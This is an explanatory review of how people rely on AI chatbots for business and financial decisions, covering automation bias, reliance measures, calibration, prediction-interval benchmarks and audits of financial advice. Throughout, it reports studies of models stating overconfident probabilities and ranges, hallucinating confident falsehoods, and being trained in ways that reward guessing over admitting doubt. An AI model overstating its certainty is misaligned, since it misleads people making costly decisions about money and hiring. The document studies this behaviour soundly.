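# Relying on Generative AI for Business and Financial Decisions: Overconfident Advice, Missing Uncertainty and Human Overreliance

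## What deferring to an AI adviser means, and how reliance is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to questions; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People now ask them where to put their savings, and firms ask them what sales to expect and which strategy to choose. Deferring to such a system means letting its answer replace one's own judgement, in whole or in part. This can be sensible, because the answer may be better than any the person would have reached alone.

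Suppose a finance director pastes eight quarters of revenue into a chatbot and asks for next quarter's sales. The chatbot forecasts £4.2 million and adds a fluent paragraph about seasonal demand. The director copies the figure into the budget, the firm hires staff based on that figure, and sales come in at £3.6 million. The forecast was wrong. It also had no range, so the director could not tell whether it was accurate to within £50,000 or £1 million. And nobody compared it with the order book. Any of these failures can occur without the others. A range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty would probably have led to more cautious hiring, even if it had been centred on the same wrong figure. Checking the order book might have caught the error even without a range.

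### Who is asking, and for what

Some consumers now ask general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a survey of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year, of whom 18% had used AI tools and 73% had done research on the internet. Chatbots are attractive because their guidance costs little or nothing and users can keep asking follow-up questions. However, the model often lacks relevant information about the user's circumstances, so someone who forgets to mention a credit-card debt may get advice suited to a person without one.

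An employee may have two AI advisers at once. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, distinguish the enterprise system that an employer supplies from the personal assistant that an employee consults for a second opinion. The firm often can't tell whether the employee has consulted a personal assistant. In their mathematical model, this uncertainty causes the harm. If employees were known to always consult a personal AI, or never to, the enterprise system's recommendation could be adjusted accordingly, but no single recommendation fits both cases. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, add the service chatbot or employer knowledge tool whose answers users reasonably take as coming from the organisation.

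The finance director will know the true sales figure in three months, but a manager who asks whether to enter a new market may wait years for the outcome, and nobody will ever see what the other choice would have brought. The reply is also harder to score, because an LLM may argue for both options, decline to choose, or recommend one with varying degrees of confidence (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

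A general chatbot differs from a traditional robo-adviser, which gives every client a fixed questionnaire about such things as age, income, time horizon and tolerance for losses, then uses a set of rules to turn the answers into a portfolio. The questionnaire is there largely to meet the regulatory requirement of suitability, which is that investment advice must fit the client's circumstances, goals and willingness to take risk. It can be crude, but if it includes a question about debts, every client is asked about them. A general chatbot may or may not ask, and two people with identical finances can get different advice because they worded their questions differently.

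### Automation bias: lessons from the cockpit

Research on deferring to machines is much older than chatbots, and much of it comes from cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it badly or let it skew their decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for what they leave the human operator to do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits.

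Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts or that they never verified, like the director who budgets for £4.2 million. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, for example when a director overlooks the loss of a major customer because the chatbot's summary left it out.

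Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Even so, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen.

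Too much trust in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students guessed that it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. Students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. An adviser that causes some errors can still be worth using if it prevents more, so we can't decide whether people should use it from a count of AI-induced mistakes alone.

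Skitka's second experiment tested a safeguard that many firms would use, adding a second person, by comparing students flying alone with two-person crews. The second person reduced neither kind of error. Putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help either. Training that explained the two errors and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The participants were students in a simulator, but *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, examined the same question with professional pilots of modern screen-based cockpits, and Skitka reports that the bias also persisted in a parallel study of two-pilot crews.

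### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People also reject good advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast how well real MBA students had done, using their application files. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same data. Depending on their group, participants first saw how the model's forecasts turned out, how their own did, both or neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

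The model was the better choice in all five studies. In one task, which involved ranking US states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. But participants who had watched the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often than those who hadn't. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had watched the model beat the human, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing a human make larger mistakes had no comparable effect on their willingness to choose the human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

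Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found an apparently opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds (the correct weight was 164). Participants moved their estimates 45% of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people. In a separate experiment, 88% chose to have their bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% still chose the algorithm.

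The two findings are compatible, as Logg and colleagues point out. Their participants had no record of the algorithm's performance, and participants in the earlier studies who had seen no record also preferred the model or were indifferent. So appreciation tends to appear when people have no track record to look at, and aversion once they have watched the machine err, especially if the alternative is their own judgement. If that holds for chatbots, managers may never be put off a chatbot's strategic advice, because feedback arrives so late that they may not see its errors.

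Expertise also affects how much people rely on advice. Logg and colleagues gave a forecasting task to 70 US national security professionals, who heavily discounted advice from any source. They ended up less accurate than lay people who had received the same advice from an algorithm.

Whether people prefer AI or human advice also depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies in which people favoured AI only where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch. They favoured it for predicting a product's sales, but may not for planning a household's retirement, which depends on personal circumstances. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a mild average preference against AI, about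 a fifth of a standard deviation, which had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

### When following advice counts as a mistake

Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and people often show one without the other. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a charitable donation with a human or an LLM adviser. They preferred the LLM's advice, yet their final donations did not differ from those of people who had received no advice. Blanchard and colleagues would also separate reliance from scepticism (noticing that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). A director can doubt the £4.2 million, for example, and still budget for it. Nearly all the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, and few measured scepticism or verification.

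For advice that is plainly right or wrong, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives definitions that fit into a small table.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

For numerical advice, where answers are rarely exactly right, overreliance means following the advice more closely than its accuracy justifies. Underreliance means discounting advice that would have improved the decision.

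The table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. Someone who agrees with a chatbot may have reached the same answer alone. Researchers therefore often record a first decision, show the advice, and record a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies each case by whether the first decision and the advice were correct and whether the person then switched. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates rates from such cases.

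In a hypothetical case, an analyst makes 40 yes-or-no credit decisions with AI advice and at first disagrees with it on 20. The AI is right on 12 of those, and the analyst on 8. The analyst switches to the AI's answer on 9 of the 12 it got right and 4 of the 8 it got wrong, and changes no other decisions.

- The agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the advice, is 33 out of 40, or about 0.83. It makes the analyst look very deferential, but 20 of those matches involved no change of mind.
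- The switch fraction counts only the initial disagreements: 13 out of 20, or 0.65.
- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with right advice and a wrong first decision in which the analyst switched: 9 out of 12, or 0.75.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with wrong advice and a right first decision in which the analyst held firm: 4 out of 8, or 0.5.

Only the last two measures indicate whether the analyst can tell good advice from bad. This analyst accepts most of the good advice but rejects the bad advice no more than half the time.

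### Weight on advice

Estimates such as sales or returns call for a sliding scale. The usual one is weight on advice, the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A manager first expects to sell 100 units, receives advice of 140, and settles on 130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it fully.

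The right weight depends on how good the advice is compared with the person's own estimate, so a high weight is not in itself a mistake. If 138 units sell, the manager should have moved further. If 104 sell, the same weight of 0.75 has made a good first guess worse. Logg and colleagues give two benchmarks. With advice from one randomly chosen peer, people should generally split the difference, a weight of 0.5. With an algorithm that pooled the estimates of 314 people, they should have used a weight close to 1. Their average weight for the algorithm was only 0.34, though this was still more than they gave a peer.

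The measure also depends on how it is calculated. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 participants forecast municipal outcomes with preset advice labeled as coming from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The average weights on the advice were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively, which ranks the enterprise AI last. The researchers also fitted a single weight to all the forecasts pooled, which gives more influence to cases where the first estimate and the advice were far apart. By that method the enterprise AI ranked first at 0.65, and the other two were at 0.55. The margins of error on the pooled figures overlap heavily, so neither ranking is strong evidence of a real difference.

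All of these measures are harder to apply to conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may accept one argument from a reply but reject its conclusion, or absorb a model's framing over many turns before forming any estimate that researchers could treat as the first. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft, and judging reliance by whether the user eventually reached the goal, which could take a long time to find out for a strategic decision.

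### Calibration, prediction intervals and coverage

People could better judge how much to rely on an answer if it came with an accurate statement of its uncertainty. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model marks 50 answers as "80% sure", about 40 should be correct; if only 30 are, the model is overconfident. The same test works on people. Logg and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the true weight.

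The natural way to state uncertainty in a forecast is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as "£3.5 million to £4.6 million, with 90% probability". Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside such ranges. Over 20 quarters, a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the real sales figure about 18 times. If they contain it 11 times, coverage is 55% and the ranges are much too narrow, which is another form of overconfidence. One miss proves little, since good 90% intervals miss about one time in ten. Ranges can also have good coverage but be too wide to be useful. A range from zero to £100 million would contain this firm's sales every quarter but wouldn't help the director decide how many people to hire.

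## How well models know when they are wrong

A prediction interval helps the finance director only if the model has some measure of its own uncertainty and reports it. Language models do have such a measure, and it is often fairly accurate after the first stage of training, but much of this information is missing from the answer the user reads.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, assigning a probability to every possible continuation. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer.

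*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both stages of a model's training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

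The argument about pretraining rests on a link between writing statements and judging them. A model that assigns a probability to every statement can also judge statements, by counting each one as valid if its probability is above some threshold and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's rate of writing errors will be at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge. So wherever judging is hard, the model will write falsehoods, even if its training text contained none. Birthdays are hard to judge because no pattern links a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because his appears many times. Many business facts, such as a small supplier's payment record or the size of a niche market, probably appear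 rarely in training text, as most people's birthdays do.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Post-training could teach models to do this but has only partly done so, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

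They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is 90%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1, so the model scores better by abstaining. If the chance is 95%, the expected score is +0.5, so it scores better by answering. The same researchers later argued against accuracy-only tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

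Training on human preferences adds to the problem. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use it to train the assistant. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the reward model learns that preference. The assistant can then score higher for making up a plausible answer than for saying it doesn't know.

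Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Both can be right, because a system can decline the questions it can't answer correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of Kalai and colleagues' work, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. What next quarter's sales will be is surely one of those questions, so the most the director can ask for is a good forecast with an accurate estimate of how far off it might be.

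### Internal probabilities, stated confidence and tone

A model's uncertainty can show in its internal probabilities, its stated confidence and its tone. Internal probabilities are the numbers the model calculates for each possible next piece of text, which chatbot users normally never see. Stated confidence is the percentage or description the model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Tone is how certain its ordinary prose sounds when nobody has asked. A reply can sound certain even when the internal probabilities indicate uncertainty.

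The probabilities a model assigns to its answers are usually well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, showed this pattern on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open-weight models, using exam questions from 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the questions in the chat format that ordinary users see added another 2.7 points of error.

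The broadest evidence on models' stated confidence comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

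That nine-point gap doesn't show how confidence varies with difficulty. Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern long known in people. To isolate the effect of difficulty, Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die. The model then stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the real probability from official life tables. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. Sales forecasts and market-entry decisions seem closer to the hard end, so nine points may understate how overconfident models are on business questions.

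On the same task, five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were almost perfectly calibrated, with average confidence of 53.5% and a score of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence but scored 52.8%. This shows that overconfidence isn't a fixed property of language models, but it doesn't prove that reasoning models will be as well calibrated on a firm's sales, because the life tables are public and may have been in the training text.

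It's unclear whether stated confidence or internal probabilities better indicate when a model is wrong. Michael and colleagues compared them for three models and found stated confidence slightly better calibrated. But the models had written out their reasoning first, and once a model has written that the answer is C, its internal probability for C will be very high even if the earlier reasoning expressed doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found internal probabilities better calibrated. For the largest model they tested, percentages stated in the chat format had a calibration error of 41 points, compared with 11 for the internal probability that the answer was true. They had asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so a model that expressed high confidence in every option would be poorly calibrated.

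They also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when it appeared as the model's own, by 16 points in internal probabilities, 18 in stated percentages and 27 in verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

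This suggests that the director could do a quick check by presenting the chatbot's forecast as his or her own work and asking how likely it is to be right. Calibration improved when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did the equivalent, but their evidence comes from exam questions and fairly small models, and the effect was uneven. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the gap in stated percentages was only 1.5 points.

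Tone is the least studied of the three, although it may be the only one a reader can see. Standard scoring does not account for it. Michael and colleagues had to drop 54 replies in which a model answered "maybe" or said it was unsure, because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

### Tests of numerical ranges

The finance director's question has a numerical answer. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 such questions. They generated the questions from news reports, and about a quarter concern business, finance and technology, including one about the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The answers became public between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, each model could search earlier news articles before giving a 90% prediction interval.

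No model's intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%.

Some of the questions may have been easier than real forecasts. One was how many deaths from the June 2025 Air India crash had been confirmed by that October, and most of the answer was already in the news. Questions like this would tend to raise coverage.

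Qin and Andriushchenko also used an interval score, which penalises width as well as misses. Lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width of the range, plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Suppose sales come in at £3.6 million:

| 90% interval | Width | Miss | Score (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3.5m to £4.6m | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| £4.0m to £4.4m | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + (20 × 0.4) = 8.4 |
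| £0 to £100m | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The factor of 20 makes accurate reporting the best strategy. Raising the top of the range by £1 always adds £1 to its width, but cuts the penalty for a miss by £20 if sales turn out higher still. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of higher sales is above one in 20. The best range leaves a 5% chance that sales fall above it and, by the same reasoning, a 5% chance that they fall below it, which makes it a 90% interval. The benchmark applies the formula to logarithms so that a question with an answer in the billions doesn't outweigh one with an answer of 12.

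The interval score shows differences between models that coverage alone does not. GPT-5.1's ranges covered 74.6% of the answers, about the same as GPT-5.4's, but its interval score was clearly better because its ranges were better placed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were wide and still covered only 68.0%.

Coverage was lower for larger numbers. Most models exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but most were below 65% when it was above 100,000. Company revenues are usually in that top range when written out in full, and nobody has shown whether asking for the answer "in millions" would help. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times, probably because models search more on harder questions. Repeated searching may therefore be a warning sign.

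Coverage also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked for an interval without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Users who ask only for a forecast may also get a range with no confidence level. In an example from Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.1 forecasts that Montreal's population in 2027 will be about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It gives no probability, so the reader can't tell whether the true figure has an even chance of falling in that range or is almost certain to.

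All the models tended to give wider ranges where their estimates were further from the truth, so the ranges did carry information about difficulty. More reasoning usually helped. In a version of the test that supplied background text, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. Qin and Andriushchenko also report that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than older ones, although the 0.7-point gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 is within the sampling error for 1,000 questions. The newest models in the test date from early 2026 and have since had successors. If the trend has continued, current models will have smaller shortfalls in coverage.

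### FermiEval and the conformal correction

Older and smaller models did worse. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built FermiEval, a benchmark of Science Olympiad questions that ask for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for intervals at several confidence levels. On average, the 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time.

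Asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level barely changed how often its intervals contained the correct answer. They did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%. A risk manager who requested a 99% range for a worst-case plan would have got about the same protection as from a 90% range.

GPT-4o mini's internal probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it stated. When Epstein and colleagues built intervals from those probabilities, coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. They suggest that a model acts as if it draws on only part of the range of possible outcomes each time it answers, and so neglects the extremes. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the stated ranges had almost the same coverage at both levels.

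Users can also repair the ranges without touching the model, if they have a record of how its earlier ranges turned out. The method is called conformal prediction. For the finance director it would work as follows:

1. Collect the model's 90% intervals for past quarters, say 19 of them, along with the actual sales.
2. Score each quarter by how far sales fell outside the interval. If the range was £3.8 million to £4.4 million and sales were £3.6 million, the score is 0.2. If sales fell inside the range, the score is negative: £4.0 million would score −0.2, because it is £0.2 million from the nearer end.
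3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Multiply 90% by the number of quarters plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 20 = 18, so take the 18th score. Suppose it is 0.5.
4. Widen the next interval by that amount at both ends. A range of £4.0 million to £4.4 million becomes £3.5 million to £4.9 million.

If the chosen score is negative, the same procedure narrows the ranges, so it also corrects underconfidence. The corrected ranges will contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the originals were. On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the target for every model it was applied to, and cut the interval score by about 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

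The guarantee holds only if the new case and the old ones were equally likely to have come in any order. Science questions drawn at random from one pool meet that condition, but quarterly sales may not if the firm is growing or a competitor has just arrived. By the formula in step 3, the method also needs at least nine past cases for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. A retailer that forecasts demand for thousands of products can easily meet that requirement, but a firm deciding whether to enter Brazil can't, because it has too few comparable past cases.

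### Yes-or-no forecasts and human experts

Some business questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a regulator will approve a merger this year. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on future events. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. For this test, called KalshiBench, Nel instructed the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

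| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Share wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning) | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident, Claude Opus 4.5 by only 4.5 points and Qwen3 by 16. Their accuracy was less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no" would have been correct on 60% of the questions.

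Nel's headline claims include a calibration error of 39.5 points for GPT-5.2, against 12 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. These claims probably rest on a misreading of the answers. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 almost certainly gave its confidence in its own answer, since it answered "no" 231 times and gave a probability below 50% only once. The scoring would then have treated a confident and correct "no" as a confident mistake. The figures in the table largely avoid this problem, and GPT-5.2 looks similar to Qwen3 there. The claim about reasoning also conflicts with the results of Michael and colleagues and most of those from QuantSightBench, so it deserves little weight.

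Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, so its probabilities can be compared with people's. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, while a forecaster who always gave the overall rate of 40% would have scored 0.24. Nel puts superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, at 0.15 to 0.20, but on other questions, so the comparison is rough. On ForecastBench, a 2024 test that Nel cites, expert forecasters also did much better than the best models. Both results predate the models of late 2026, so they can't show whether people or models are ahead now.

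### ChatGPT and stock returns

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) compares stock return forecasts from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model released in 2024, with those of executives. The researchers gave the model ten years of a stock's monthly returns without naming the stock, and asked for the next month's expected return. They also asked for a low figure that the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% interval. They did this for 500 randomly chosen combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023, and got 485 usable replies.

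GPT-4o's intervals contained the actual return 69.3% of the time. In a survey of chief financial officers by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, only 36% of returns fell inside the executives' 80% intervals. However, the executives were forecasting the whole market, while GPT-4o was forecasting single stocks and was given ten years of data. Chen and colleagues note from other research that people also do better when they have the data.

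Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns as the interval would have covered 78.0% of outcomes, more than GPT-4o's intervals did. In an earlier draft of the study, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) reported coverage of 76.9% from a larger sample and described the model as much better than people at gauging risk. In the 2025 version, they still find it better calibrated than executives but now describe its intervals as too narrow. More returns were above the high figure (19.3%) than below the low one (11.4%).

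GPT-4o underestimated large gains but was too optimistic on average. It predicted a mean monthly return of 2.0%, while the past returns it had just been shown averaged 1.38% and the actual returns averaged 1.12%. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, it gave a mean of 4.11%, which would compound to about 62% a year.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank ten stocks by their expected return over the next week, in 1,283 contests that people had entered on a forecasting website. The model put heavy weight on the latest returns, as if stocks that had done well would keep doing well. Stocks in the contests tended to reverse over the following week, so the ones it ranked higher did slightly worse on average. Its average stated confidence was 0.73 in the 2024 draft, and taking that confidence into account did not improve the forecasts.

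Better prompts helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step, use a suitable statistical model or avoid human biases left its return forecasts too high. In a separate task about the direction of the whole market, summarising the research on investors' tendency to extrapolate reduced the weight on the latest month by about a third. The format of the data mattered more than most instructions. Forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher when the same history appeared as a chart of returns rather than a chart of prices, a choice few investors would expect to change the advice.

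### What overconfidence costs

An investor who takes a model's stated confidence at face value will bet too much. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) proposes a benchmark designed around this risk. Each model must give the probability that a share price will rise by a set time that day and an 80% interval for the return, using only information available at the time of the forecast. So far the benchmark has had only a trial run of 33 forecasts, covering three stocks on one day, which is too few to support reliable conclusions about any model. The trial also reports that 83% of returns fell within the intervals given by models that made three forecasts each, but with three forecasts that figure can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

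The danger itself is easy to work out. Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly at even money, so that a winning bet earns the amount staked and a losing bet forfeits it. If the chance of winning is *p* and the investor stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth each time, the expected growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet is

growth = *p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

Growth is highest when the investor stakes a fraction *f* = 2*p* − 1 of their wealth, where *p* is the chance of winning. This is known as the Kelly stake, and it is 10% of wealth when the true chance is 55%. An adviser who overstates the chance leads the investor to stake more. The table shows what happens to £10,000 over 100 bets if the investor wins 55 of them.

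| Chance the adviser states | Stake | Growth per bet | Wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | £10,000 |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | +0.005 | about £16,500 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.0001 | about £9,900 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.045 | about £110 |

The adviser has a real edge in every row, since the bets win more often than they lose. Overstating that edge by five points wipes out the growth, and overstating it by 15 loses nearly all the money. Fifteen points is also the gap between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy on KalshiBench. The losses occur because a 40% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves 84% of the original sum, so an investor who stakes 40% on each bet needs to win far more than half the time to break even.

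Few people stake 40% of their wealth on one bet, and cautious investors often stake half of what the formula recommends. If the adviser states 70%, half is still 20% of their wealth, which is enough to remove all the growth. A firm can't enter a market 100 times, so its results would depend more on luck than those in the table do. But it still has to decide how much to commit, and an overstated probability of success makes a larger commitment look justified. If the adviser instead understates the probability at 50%, the investor has no reason to bet and misses a gain of about £6,500.

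## Audits of the personal financial advice that models give

When people ask a chatbot what to do with their savings, it usually suggests a plan, such as keeping six months' spending in cash and putting the rest into a stock fund, and rarely gives a probability. Researchers audit this advice by sending a model the details of many clients, turning its replies into numbers and looking for patterns. The clients are often invented, and nobody acts on the advice.

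In an audit, researchers can change one detail, such as the client's sex, and see whether the advice changes. They can also repeat a request to see how much the advice varies, and check what it leaves out. An audit can't show that anyone lost money, because that depends on whether people follow the advice and how markets then perform. To judge the advice, researchers need a standard to compare it with. Some have used economic theory, others a global stock fund or human advisers, and a portfolio that looks fine by one standard can look poor by another.

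### A simulated lifetime of following GPT-5.2

In most audits, researchers write the clients' questions. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 1,000 US adults to write their own, and kept the questions from 952. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

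The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. Each simulated year had five steps:

1. Take a simulated person, such as a 26-year-old who earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved.
2. Pick at random a set of questions from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and swap in the simulated person's figures.
3. Send the questions to GPT-5.2, with an instruction to answer in 200 words or fewer.
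4. Have a smaller model turn the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. Draw the year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and start again with the person a year older.

They did this for 1,000 simulated people, starting at age 22. The main benchmark was life-cycle theory, the usual economic account of how households should save. It recommends building a reserve, saving during working life to keep spending steady, owning a broad mix of stocks, and holding less in stocks later in life.

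The advice was good on these broad points. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, and nearly all had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. On average they kept about 65% of their savings in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the percentage fell after about age 45. GPT-5.2's replies also covered things people hadn't asked about. For example, 84% of the replies mentioned having money within easy reach, compared with 6% of respondents.

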